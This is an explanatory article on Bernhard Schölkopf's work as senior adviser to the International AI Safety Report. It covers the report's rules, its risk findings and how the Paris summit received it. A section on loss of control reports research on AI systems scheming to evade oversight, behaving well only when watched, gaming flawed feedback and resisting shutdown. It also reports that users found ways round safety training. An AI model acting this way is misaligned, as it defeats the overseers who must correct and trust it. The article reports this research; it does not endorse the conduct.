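# Bernhard Schölkopf as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

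## How the report began and what its senior advisers did, 2023 to January 2025

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how those risks might be managed, but it does not recommend policies. The UK government commissioned it after a summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute in Quebec, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

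Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher in Tübingen, Germany, was a senior adviser to both full editions but not to the interim version. The Chair appoints researchers as senior advisers to help the writers. Under the rules, they have no vote on the text, so Schölkopf's name on the list is weaker evidence of his views on AI risk than it may seem.

### The commission and the interim report

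On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first global summit on AI. The countries present agreed to support a joint scientific report, and Bengio became its chair. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio traced the mandate to a resolution by 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. That panel takes years to produce an assessment, whereas Bengio's group had about six months for its first publication.

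The UK supplied the secretariat, housed in its AI Safety Institute. On 1 February 2024 the UK government published the project's rules, a short list of principles and procedures, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The first version was due in the second quarter of 2024 and the second in the fourth. The first came out on time, for the Seoul summit in May. The second was a few weeks late. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and the full report appeared on 29 January 2025.

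Seventy-five experts produced the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, disinformation, and cyber or biological attacks. Malfunctions range from biased or unreliable products to loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include effects on jobs, privacy, the environment and market concentration.

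The contributors wrote that they disagreed on the central question of how fast AI would advance. Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The contributors stated more firmly that researchers could not explain in human-understandable terms how general-purpose models arrive at their outputs, and that no existing technique offered a quantitative guarantee that an advanced model was safe.

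In a closing note, Bengio explained that because of the short schedule, the group had taken input only from the writers, the senior advisers and some experts on particular sections, including a very limited set of civil society organisations. It had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited both companies and civil society to submit evidence for the full report.

### Schölkopf's research

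Schölkopf was born in 1968 and studied physics, mathematics and philosophy in Tübingen and London before taking a doctorate in computer science in Berlin in 1997. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Bernhard Schölkopf elected for UN AI scientific panel*, he is one of the institute's founding directors and has led its Empirical Inference department since 2011. He also directs the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European network of AI research centres that he helped to launch in 2018. The 2025 report lists the ELLIS Institute as his affiliation. He won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, in 2018.

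Schölkopf first became known for his work on kernel methods. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. These scores let an algorithm work as if the data were in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary may separate two classes that no straight line could separate before. In about 2005 he turned to causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what, which is the work most relevant to how he talks about AI.

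Schölkopf often uses the example of storks. In European countries, the number of storks is correlated with the human birth rate. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) lists three possible explanations: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or a third factor, such as economic development, drives both. Without further assumptions, any data on these two quantities that fit one explanation will fit the other two equally well, so collecting more of the same data will not show which is right.

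An intervention that doubled the number of storks and left everything else alone would change the birth rate under the first story but not under the other two. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses this idea to define a causal effect. $X$ has a causal effect on $Y$ if there are two values of $X$ such that setting $X$ to one of them gives a different distribution of $Y$ than setting it to the other. Setting $X$ is different from observing it, just as putting storks in a region is different from observing a region that happens to have many.

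The formal version is a structural causal model, which comes out of the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Every variable gets an equation

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

in which $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in a diagram of arrows) and $U_i$ for everything else that affects it. To model an intervention, one deletes the equation for the variable in question and puts a constant in its place. In the third stork story, births depend on development and on noise. Storks do not appear in that equation, so fixing their number changes nothing. A purely statistical model of storks and births contains only their joint distribution and cannot answer the question at all.

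With three or more variables, researchers can rule out some diagrams without an experiment by checking which variables become independent once others are held fixed, though this doesn't always leave only one diagram. Schölkopf's group also spent about a decade on the harder two-variable case, which requires extra assumptions about the functions $f_i$. Sometimes conditions change by themselves, which serves the same purpose as an experiment. Schölkopf has said that his team used this last approach on data from the Kepler space telescope and found several planets around other stars.

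Most machine learning assumes that the examples a system is given in use come from the same source as the examples it learned from. Mathematical guarantees about learning algorithms rely on this assumption. When it fails, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen put it, "all bets are off". A vision system may recognise cows very accurately and still miss a cow on a beach, because it learned a correlation between cows and their usual surroundings, and its training pictures rarely showed cows on beaches. The two researchers argue that a model of the underlying causes would be more reliable when the surroundings change.

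Bengio shares this interest. He co-wrote *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a much-discussed overview, with Schölkopf, Locatello and four others. It addresses the problem that most causal methods take the relevant variables as given, whereas a machine usually receives something like raw pixels and would have to discover that the scene contains objects that can act on one another. Bengio had therefore already worked with Schölkopf when, as Chair, he appointed him. Whether that played any part in the appointment is not public.

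### What he said about AI before 2025

Schölkopf's public remarks from these years are mostly about what AI systems cannot do and why people overrate them. In *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf*, published in Times Higher Education in October 2019, he credited the field with major progress on object recognition and translation, but pointed out that in both cases the future looks the same as the past. He said machines were not very good at applying what they had learned to a related but different problem, and he saw a danger of extrapolating naively from impressive results. He called everything to do with super-intelligence hype "at this point".

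He made that last remark three years before ChatGPT, about systems that mostly did one task each, and he himself limited the judgement to that time. It was therefore not a view of the models that the 2025 report discusses.

He returned to the theme in *Don’t chase after the Americans*, an interview with Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. The interview is undated, but the interviewer refers to a year of ChatGPT headlines and to the launch of the ELLIS Institute "this summer", which points to late 2023. By then his tone about the systems had warmed. He found it "absolutely fascinating" how well large language models work and described them as a kind of distillation of humanity's written culture. He worried that because talking to a chatbot feels almost like talking to a person, users are tempted to credit it with properties it does not have. He also warned of "a danger of thinking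 that the problem of intelligence is solved" and that we understand how it works.

The second half of that warning is close to what the interim report concluded a few months later about researchers' inability to explain model outputs. The overlap is unremarkable, since very many machine-learning researchers would have agreed with both.

In the same interview he said that neural networks "start from scratch for every problem", whereas a person who has learned to recognise dogs needs only a few examples of cats. This is truer of 2010s image classifiers than of large language models, which can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. His underlying point, that nobody had really worked out how humans do this, doesn't depend on the comparison with neural networks.

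Schölkopf still thought AI was important. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, he argued that the current transformation is "potentially even more significant than the first two industrial revolutions". He reasoned that humans dominate the planet because they can process information, and the new machines also process information, whereas steam and electricity only supplied energy. He had also written about this for a general audience in a March 2018 opinion piece in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Die kybernetische Revolution* ("The cybernetic revolution") (Schölkopf, 2018). One can hold this view and still think that talk of super-intelligence is hype, because a technology can reorganise an economy without being smarter than the people in it.

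The harms he named in 2019 were fairly concrete. Tiny, deliberate changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a vision system confuse traffic signs, which he called a dangerous error. He raised ethical questions about privacy and "clickwork", the work of labelling data for machines to learn from. He noted that China was beginning to use machine learning to observe citizens and steer their behaviour, and thought it hard to predict where that would lead. Neither interview mentions AI-enabled cyber attacks or biological weapons, which each have their own section in the interim report.

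The Hector Fellow Academy's *Video portrait Hector Fellow Bernhard Schölkopf*, which is sometimes grouped with these sources, dates from 19 March 2025, seven weeks after the full report came out, so it cannot show what he thought when he joined. In it, he discusses the opportunities and risks of AI, including its influence on politics and public opinion, and argues for a responsible approach and strong European research.

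### Joining the senior advisers

The interim report lists 26 senior advisers, and Schölkopf is not among them. The full report, Bengio, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, lists 32, and he is. Seven names are new:

- Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University
- Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a pioneer of neural networks
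- Susan Leavy of University College Dublin
- Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Clara Neppel of the engineering association IEEE
- Schölkopf

Paul Christiano, who had moved to the US AI Safety Institute, was the only person to leave the list. Schölkopf was not on the interim list, so he joined after it closed. Neither report gives a date or a reason for his appointment. There are many possible reasons he did not join earlier; for example, he may have been too busy, or he may not have been asked.

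He joined a group whose members held different views on AI risk. Bengio described the original 26 as having "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". For example, Stuart Russell of Berkeley has argued for years that humans could lose control of advanced AI, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton has been one of the better-known critics of such forecasts. Both were senior advisers in 2024 and stayed on for 2025, so one can't infer a person's position on AI risk from the role alone.

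### What the role involved

The principles and procedures of February 2024 covered both the interim report and the full report of January 2025. They describe the role of senior adviser very briefly, and the other roles in more detail. The Chair appoints senior advisers to provide "direction, advice, and support to the writing group". The secretariat publishes their names, and the advisers take "shared credit as contributors to the Report".

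| Role | Who chooses them | Task | Power over the text | Formal right to record dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK commissioned Bengio | Oversees the report from beginning to end | Final say on scope, writers, content and wording | Not needed |
| Writing group | The Chair | Drafts the text | Drafting, subject to the Chair | None in the rules |
| Senior advisers | The Chair | Give the writers direction, advice and support | Advice only | None in the rules |
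| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international organisations | Advises the Chair and comments on drafts | Advice only | Yes, in a footnote or appendix |

The two groups of advisers differ most in the last column. The panel had to meet at least twice during each report, and the secretariat had to send it a near-final version. The Chair was to seek consensus among its members. If that failed, he decided, and any member who still disagreed could have the disagreement noted in the report. The UK government's rules set no minimum number of meetings for senior advisers, do not entitle them to see the near-final draft and give them no dissent procedure. They may well have seen drafts and argued over them at length, but nothing required anyone to record the arguments.

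The panel's purpose probably explains this. Its members spoke for the bodies that had nominated them, and some were serving officials. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*, for instance, includes the assistant chief executive of Singapore's media development authority. A government whose nominee disliked a passage needed a way to distance itself from the text, while a professor whom the Chair had picked for his expertise had less need of one.

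Germany's member of the panel was Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). DFKI's *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit* describes him as the German government's representative. Krüger could have asked for a footnote, whereas Schölkopf, who represented only himself, could press the writers to change something and, if they refused, presumably take his name off the list.

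The interim report records dissent on a page headed "Differing views". It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member of the panel. In the first he objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought the language could leave readers believing the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second he asked for future versions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and to cover the range of possible regulation as well as technical fixes. He also wanted them to address human rights assessments, and considered their absence a significant omission.

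Seoighe was the only one of 32 panel members to use the procedure. According to the report's summary, the contributors continued to disagree on questions "minor and major", so the other 31 were probably not all content. Most of them probably got enough changes during drafting, or did not think their remaining objections were worth a public note. The contents page of the 2025 report lists no "Differing views" section, although the rules also allowed for footnotes.

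Silence from senior advisers is even harder to interpret than silence from panel members, because the rules gave the advisers no place to speak. Both reports address this with a disclaimer near the front that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", or of the governments that supported it. Read literally, the disclaimer means that no finding in the 2025 report, including those on loss of control, can be cited as the opinion of Schölkopf, or even of Bengio, who had the final say over every sentence.

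Advisers to the full 2025 report were part of a much larger group than advisers to the interim report had been. Bengio and colleagues put the number of contributors at 96, of whom 32, or a third, were senior advisers. More outside readers also reviewed the text, as Bengio had promised. The acknowledgements thank 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, for their reviews.

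No known public record shows which passages Schölkopf read, what he said about them or whether the writers changed anything as a result. The closest thing to an account comes from his own institute, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, whose *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that he was a senior adviser in 2025 and returned for the next edition. It names the sections his colleague Maksym Andriushchenko oversaw as a chapter lead for that later edition, but gives only Schölkopf's title.

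## What the January 2025 report concluded about risk and uncertainty

The UK government's page for the report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), lists its three questions, on AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to reduce them. Bengio and colleagues answered that capabilities had risen quickly and that further progress might be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Some harms were already well established, and evidence of others was gradually emerging. Techniques for managing the risks existed, but they had serious limits and lacked the numerical guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. The capability figures behind these answers describe the AI of late 2024.

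### What the systems could do and how fast they might improve

Most experts agreed that the best systems could hold fluent conversations in many languages, help programmers with small and medium-sized tasks, and solve textbook science problems up to graduate level. Most also agreed that the systems could not use robots to do housework, complete a project of several days on their own, or consistently avoid false statements.

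Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, show how fast AI models had improved. People without a doctorate in the subject fail these questions even with internet access. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 33% right in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o got 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview got 70% that September, about the same as experts with the relevant doctorate. Mila, Bengio's institute, led with this result in its press statement, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). But the scores only measure performance on a test. When researchers added irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 17.5%.

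Experts disagreed about how AI would progress largely because they disagreed about how much scaling, or training models on more data with more computing power ("compute"), could achieve. Supporters pointed to scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance that had held as compute grew at least a million-fold. Critics replied that the systems rely partly on memorisation and lack common sense, causal reasoning (Schölkopf's field) and an understanding of the physical world, and that more compute might not provide these abilities.

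The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, Bengio and colleagues projected, some models would use roughly 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Seven full years of fourfold growth actually give more than that:

$$4^7 = 16{,}384$$

At fourfold growth each year, compute increases 10,000-fold in about 6.6 years, so the rounded figure fits a period from mid-2023 to early 2030. The difference hardly matters, because estimates of the compute used by individual models are uncertain by a factor of two, or by a factor of five for models such as GPT-4, whose compute is undisclosed.

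Whether developers can keep this up is a harder question, and the report has estimates for several bottlenecks:

- **Chips.** Manufacturers could probably make enough by 2030 for a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's.
- **Electricity.** The largest runs in 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. One company had recently bought a data centre with a supply of 0.96 gigawatts.
- **Data.** Developers might exhaust human-written text on the internet by 2030. Images, video and other data could stretch the supply, but nobody knows how well training on one kind of data carries over to another.
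- **Communication between chips.** Some estimates put a hard limit somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's compute. The low end of that range is the projection itself.
- **Money.** Training costs had been growing two to three times a year. Starting from GPT-4's estimated $40 million, seven more years of that would mean somewhere between $5 billion and $87 billion for a single run.

Bengio and colleagues thought growth at this pace was likely feasible until 2030, and that the bottlenecks were more likely to limit it after that. They considered it unclear how much more capable 10,000 times the compute would make a model, or whether the returns would justify the expense.

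### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The full report keeps the interim report's three classes of risk, which group risks by cause. Each class contains both documented and disputed harms. Bengio and colleagues list scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable outputs, and privacy violations as documented. The disputed harms are large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. Some experts thought these were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

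Among the malicious uses, fake content had the most recorded victims but some of the weakest statistics. Most reports of harm were anecdotal, partly because banks and victims often keep quiet. Criminals had cloned voices to trick people into transferring money. A 2019 study found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic, and in a UK survey, 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake in the previous six months.

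Researchers had good evidence that AI can write persuasive text, but much less evidence that using it to manipulate public opinion has any effect. In one experiment, people rated AI-written fake news as about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news, but shared both at about the same rate, 12%. A review of 99 studies of fake news found that only eight had tried to measure direct effects. Some researchers argued that propagandists already had enough content and struggled mainly to get people to see it, in which case cheaper content would matter little.

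AI's capabilities in cyber offence were improving faster. On one benchmark, o1 found 79% of software vulnerabilities without help, against 21% for GPT-4o four months earlier. Google used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, leading to a fix. But on another benchmark, models working without guidance solved no challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. State-sponsored hackers had reportedly used AI for fairly routine tasks such as translating technical papers and fixing scripts. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Hospitals and power companies are slow to adopt new defences, and much old code contains flaws that nobody has looked for.

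The evidence on biological and chemical attacks came mostly from tests of plans and knowledge. Evaluators preferred the plans that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for producing biological weapons to plans by experts with a doctorate 72% of the time. OpenAI responded by raising its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". OpenAI had not tested whether the plans would help a novice, and an attacker would still need materials, money and laboratory skill.

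Malfunctions cause harm that no one intended. Lawyers had submitted briefs citing precedents that a chatbot made up, and faced professional consequences. Researchers studying bias had found that language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English, and that models screening CVs often favoured White women's names over Black women's. Attempts to correct bias can also cause errors. Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of the Second World War with diverse ethnicities, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure diversity without foreseeing such a request. Mathematical results also show that some definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, though researchers disagreed about how much this matters in practice.

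Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI rather than from any single model's capabilities.

| Risk | Evidence in the report | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, by one estimate | Whether new jobs and higher demand would make up for the losses |
| Research divide | US developers produced 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023 | Whether training programmes and data centres in poorer countries would narrow the gap |
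| Market concentration | Three companies controlled 67% of cloud computing | How a fault in one widely used model would spread |
| Environment | Data centres and data transmission produced about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions | How much of this was due to general-purpose AI, and how fast it would grow |
| Privacy | Researchers had recovered training data that models had memorised | How often private information leaks in ordinary use |
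| Copyright | Websites had put up more barriers to AI companies' data-collecting programs | Whether training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful in the US |

AI accounted for 10% to 28% of data centres' energy use, but this works out at only 0.1% to 0.28% of energy-related emissions. Bengio and colleagues called this contribution moderate but rapidly growing.

Four months after its release, ChatGPT had already reduced the monthly earnings of writers on one online labour platform by 5.2%. But customer service agents who used AI became 14% more productive on average. Economists disagreed about how AI would affect jobs and wages overall. Some thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. Much of the dispute was about how capable AI would become and how quickly businesses would adopt it.

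The report lists privacy among the established harms, but according to its chapter on privacy, researchers had not found evidence of widespread violations. They had established that models can leak personal information, but no major AI company had reported a high-profile leak of user data.

### Why experts disagreed about loss of control

The experts were especially divided on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reported that some considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the outcome could be so bad. The report did not estimate how many experts held each view, so readers cannot tell whether any was a fringe position. All agreed that the systems of the time were not capable of causing it.

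Loss of control could be passive, in that people might hand decisions to systems that work too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check, or might stop checking because they trust them. Most of the research is about active loss of control, in which a system itself undermines control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. This would happen only if a system had the ability to undermine control and used it.

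Researchers had drawn up a list of relevant abilities, including deception, hacking, persuasion and self-copying. An outside organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. Nobody knew which combination of abilities would be enough, which also depends on the safeguards in place. This part of the dispute is mostly about the pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to gain sufficient abilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out.

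A system might use such abilities because a person told it to, but most of the concern is about misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of both its developers and its users. One cause is bad feedback during training. In one study, people with little time rated summaries written by an AI system, and the system learned to write more convincing but less accurate summaries, some with invented quotations.

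Misalignment can also arise when the feedback is correct. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. A more capable system might similarly learn to behave well only when someone is watching. There was little evidence on how likely this is in practice.

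The research gave reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive outputs, and systems usually generalise better when they learn from more varied examples. But people find it harder to judge work on more complex tasks, and more capable systems are sometimes better at finding behaviour that is mistakenly rewarded.

Some researchers also argue mathematically that most goals are easier to achieve without interference, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to escape oversight. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The argument's main weakness is that some of its key models falsely assume that every way of generalising from the training data is equally likely. It is also unclear what it means for a language model to have a "goal", and researchers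 cannot observe one directly. The argument is a good reason to worry about a capable system with the wrong goals, but a poor guide to how often training would produce one.

Experts disagreed even about the consequences. Some took human extinction seriously as a possible outcome, but Bengio and colleagues noted that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

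### The evidence dilemma

A government that wants to reduce a risk of this sort has to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues called the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", and their short example was cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of AI making it easy. Biological weapons are a more serious case, and the report's evidence on them shows how the dilemma arises:

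1. Capabilities can jump from one model to the next. When the interim report came out in May 2024, AI-written laboratory plans were no significant improvement on what people could compile from the internet. By September, evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of experts with a doctorate 80% of the time.
2. Evidence about real danger arrives more slowly. Nobody had published a test of how well novices carry out laboratory work with a model's help. Treaties and safety rules limit what researchers may try, and much of the information about possible attackers is secret.
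3. Acting early has a cost. The tools that could help someone design a toxin also help researchers design medicines, and restrictions could turn out to be unnecessary if laboratory skill remains the real obstacle.
4. Waiting could cost more. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies. Even one of the largest such models of 2024 fitted on a USB stick.

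A government therefore has to choose before it knows which mistake it is making. Bengio and colleagues described two approaches that might ease the problem. A company can commit to adding protections if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, or a regulator can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Neither removes the dilemma, because both rely on tests that can detect the danger in time.

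### Why safety methods fell short

Existing tests mostly spot-checked how a model behaves in particular situations. Users can type anything, in thousands of languages and for purposes the developer never considered, so no set of tests comes close to covering real use. Tests can overestimate a model's abilities if the questions were in its training data, or miss abilities that better prompting or added software tools might bring out. Outside evaluators often had too little time and access to test models properly. Users found ways around o1's safety training within days of its release.

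Developers could not explain a model's outputs because they had not designed its workings. Search engine developers can say what each part of their code does and investigate why the engine returned a particular result. With a general-purpose model, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers millions of times until the outputs match the training data. Nobody assigns a task to any of these numbers, and the model represents information across many of them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, had made progress, but their methods required large simplifications and sometimes gave misleading results.

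These two problems largely explain the lack of quantitative guarantees. Some nuclear regulators require operators to calculate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. Operators can do this by modelling how the failure of one part affects the rest of the plant. AI developers could not list the situations in which their product would be used or work out its behaviour from its parts. As Bengio and colleagues put it, computer scientists could not guarantee that "System X will not do Y".

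The available methods still reduced risk. Developers can train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, and keep a human involved in important decisions. Attackers could get around many of these safeguards with low to moderate effort, and researchers had removed GPT-3.5's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues favoured using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still work. They thought this would help against accidents and misuse but would generally not be enough for the systemic risks.

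A developer that spends longer on testing may also lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't. Direct studies of safety spending by AI companies were lacking, so this concern rested on economic theory and experience in other industries, such as early commercial aviation.

### The Chair's note on o3

The report was slightly out of date when it appeared. After the writers finished in early December, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. The model did significantly better than any earlier one on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts had thought out of reach until recently. In one of the report's few statements of personal opinion, Bengio wrote that he had been one of them.

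Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. They suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limitations through "inference scaling", letting a trained model use more computation on each problem. This would be in addition to the projected 10,000-fold increase in compute by 2030, which covers only training. Inference scaling makes models more expensive to use, but Bengio pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down.

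Bengio asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He thought o3 was relevant to cyber and biological attacks, jobs, energy use and loss of control, and could also help defend against misuse and malfunctions. No public information was available yet on how o3 handled open-ended work outside tests, and he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

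## How the first full report was received in 2025

The report came out twelve days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, for which Bengio's group had written it. British and French ministers welcomed it. In the UK Government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, said it would give decision-makers the scientific evidence they needed. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, said it would inform "crucial discussions" at the summit. But the summit's main programme hardly covered it.

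### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France replaced "Safety" in the summit's name with "Action" and widened the agenda to innovation and economic opportunity. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

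Bengio presented the report at events around the summit. He spoke at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, on the Thursday before the summit opened. He began with well-established risks such as fake content, then covered cyber and biological attacks before turning to loss of control. The Sun ran the headline *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, which focused on the risk that the report's experts disagreed about most. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique hosted a second presentation on the last day of the summit, at a conference it ran with Microsoft and others (Renaissance Numérique, 2025).

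Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who was in Paris, complained in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Other groups presented their work on security threats in hotels around the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* gives the same account. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

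*What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, by Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, points out that the summit's declaration does not mention the report. Some of the declaration's topics overlap with the report's systemic risks: unequal access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy use. It also has a line on "information integrity", but nothing on cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The overlap is poor evidence that the drafters used the report. These subjects had been on governments' agendas for years, and the draft published in Transformer's *Leaked*, which the final text matched, is dated 30 January, one day after the report came out. The declaration endorses a different scientific assessment of AI, the panel that the UN was planning to set up.

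About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit declaration, but the US and the UK did not. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, explained the US refusal by citing a speech in which Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Many people in Paris suspected that the wording on diversity and inclusion mattered too. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in the Times that the US wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the UN. Of these, the declaration omitted only existential risk, which the January draft had already left out.

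The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. By this account, the UK wanted more about security while the US wanted less regulation. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interprets the British refusal to sign as a possible sign that the UK was willing to defend what the first summit had started. A less flattering explanation is that the UK may have followed the US. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had suggested that the UK should strongly consider not signing if the US wasn't going to. The public statements don't settle which explanation is right.

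Bengio wrote on X that, given the science, world leaders needed to take AI's risks much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for "greater focus and urgency". Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers, called the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". At a workshop of national AI safety institutes, Knott heard speakers call the summit a wasted opportunity and say it should have featured the report more.

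Others were happier with the change of direction. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing in *Expert Comment* for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called the declaration a "welcome shift away" from the focus on AI safety, though they too thought the summit had missed a chance to improve global governance. Among those who favoured the change, ITU's *AI Action Summit report*, on the website of the UN's telecommunications agency, contains the most direct criticism of the International AI Safety Report. It describes the safety report as long, citing a former Chinese ambassador to the UK who suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". The complaint about length is fair, since the safety report has nearly 300 pages. The second criticism is odd, because Bengio and colleagues recommended no rules and spent much of their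 last chapter on tools.

### The comparison with the UN climate panel

The UK government and some journalists repeated Bengio's comparison of the report with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The comparison fits their shared purpose of giving governments a common picture of the science, but it fits the way governments take part much less well.

Five months before the full report appeared, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) compared its process with the IPCC's in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin School. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. But governments can more easily build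 the findings into their policies because they have already agreed to the wording. The AI report involved a few dozen mostly high-income countries. The UK alone wrote its procedures, and the Chair made the final decisions.

No government had approved the findings, so ignoring them in Paris twelve days later didn't contradict anything a government had signed. This may help explain what happened there, but approval might not have changed the outcome, since governments don't always act on the IPCC summaries they approve.

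An AI assessment also has problems that a climate assessment mostly doesn't. Companies own much of the best data, AI's effects are harder to measure and predict, and the leading countries see AI as a strategic asset. Relying on peer-reviewed papers, as the IPCC largely does, would exclude much of the latest work.

Pouget and colleagues therefore doubted that any one body could do the whole job. They wanted the UN to run a slow, broad assessment of benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists to keep producing a narrow annual report on the most advanced systems. They suggested the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts for the annual report. None had taken it on by January 2025, when the UK Government said it would keep supplying the secretariat until the report had a permanent host, with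 Bengio as chair for the rest of the year.

### Roel Dobbe's critique

The most detailed academic criticism was Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which appeared on 5 February, a week after the report. It argued that Bengio and colleagues had looked for safety in the wrong place. Dobbe works at Delft University of Technology on system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex, software-based systems. He relies heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field.

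In system safety, safety is a property of a whole arrangement of people, organisations, working procedures and software. Examining a single component can't establish it, so a claim that an AI model is safe means little until one knows who will use it, for what, and what happens when it goes wrong. Dobbe objected that the report's glossary defines a "system" as one or more AI models combined with parts such as user interfaces or content filters, leaving out users and operators. The definition steers readers towards better filters and away from measures like training staff, changing a work procedure or banning a use altogether.

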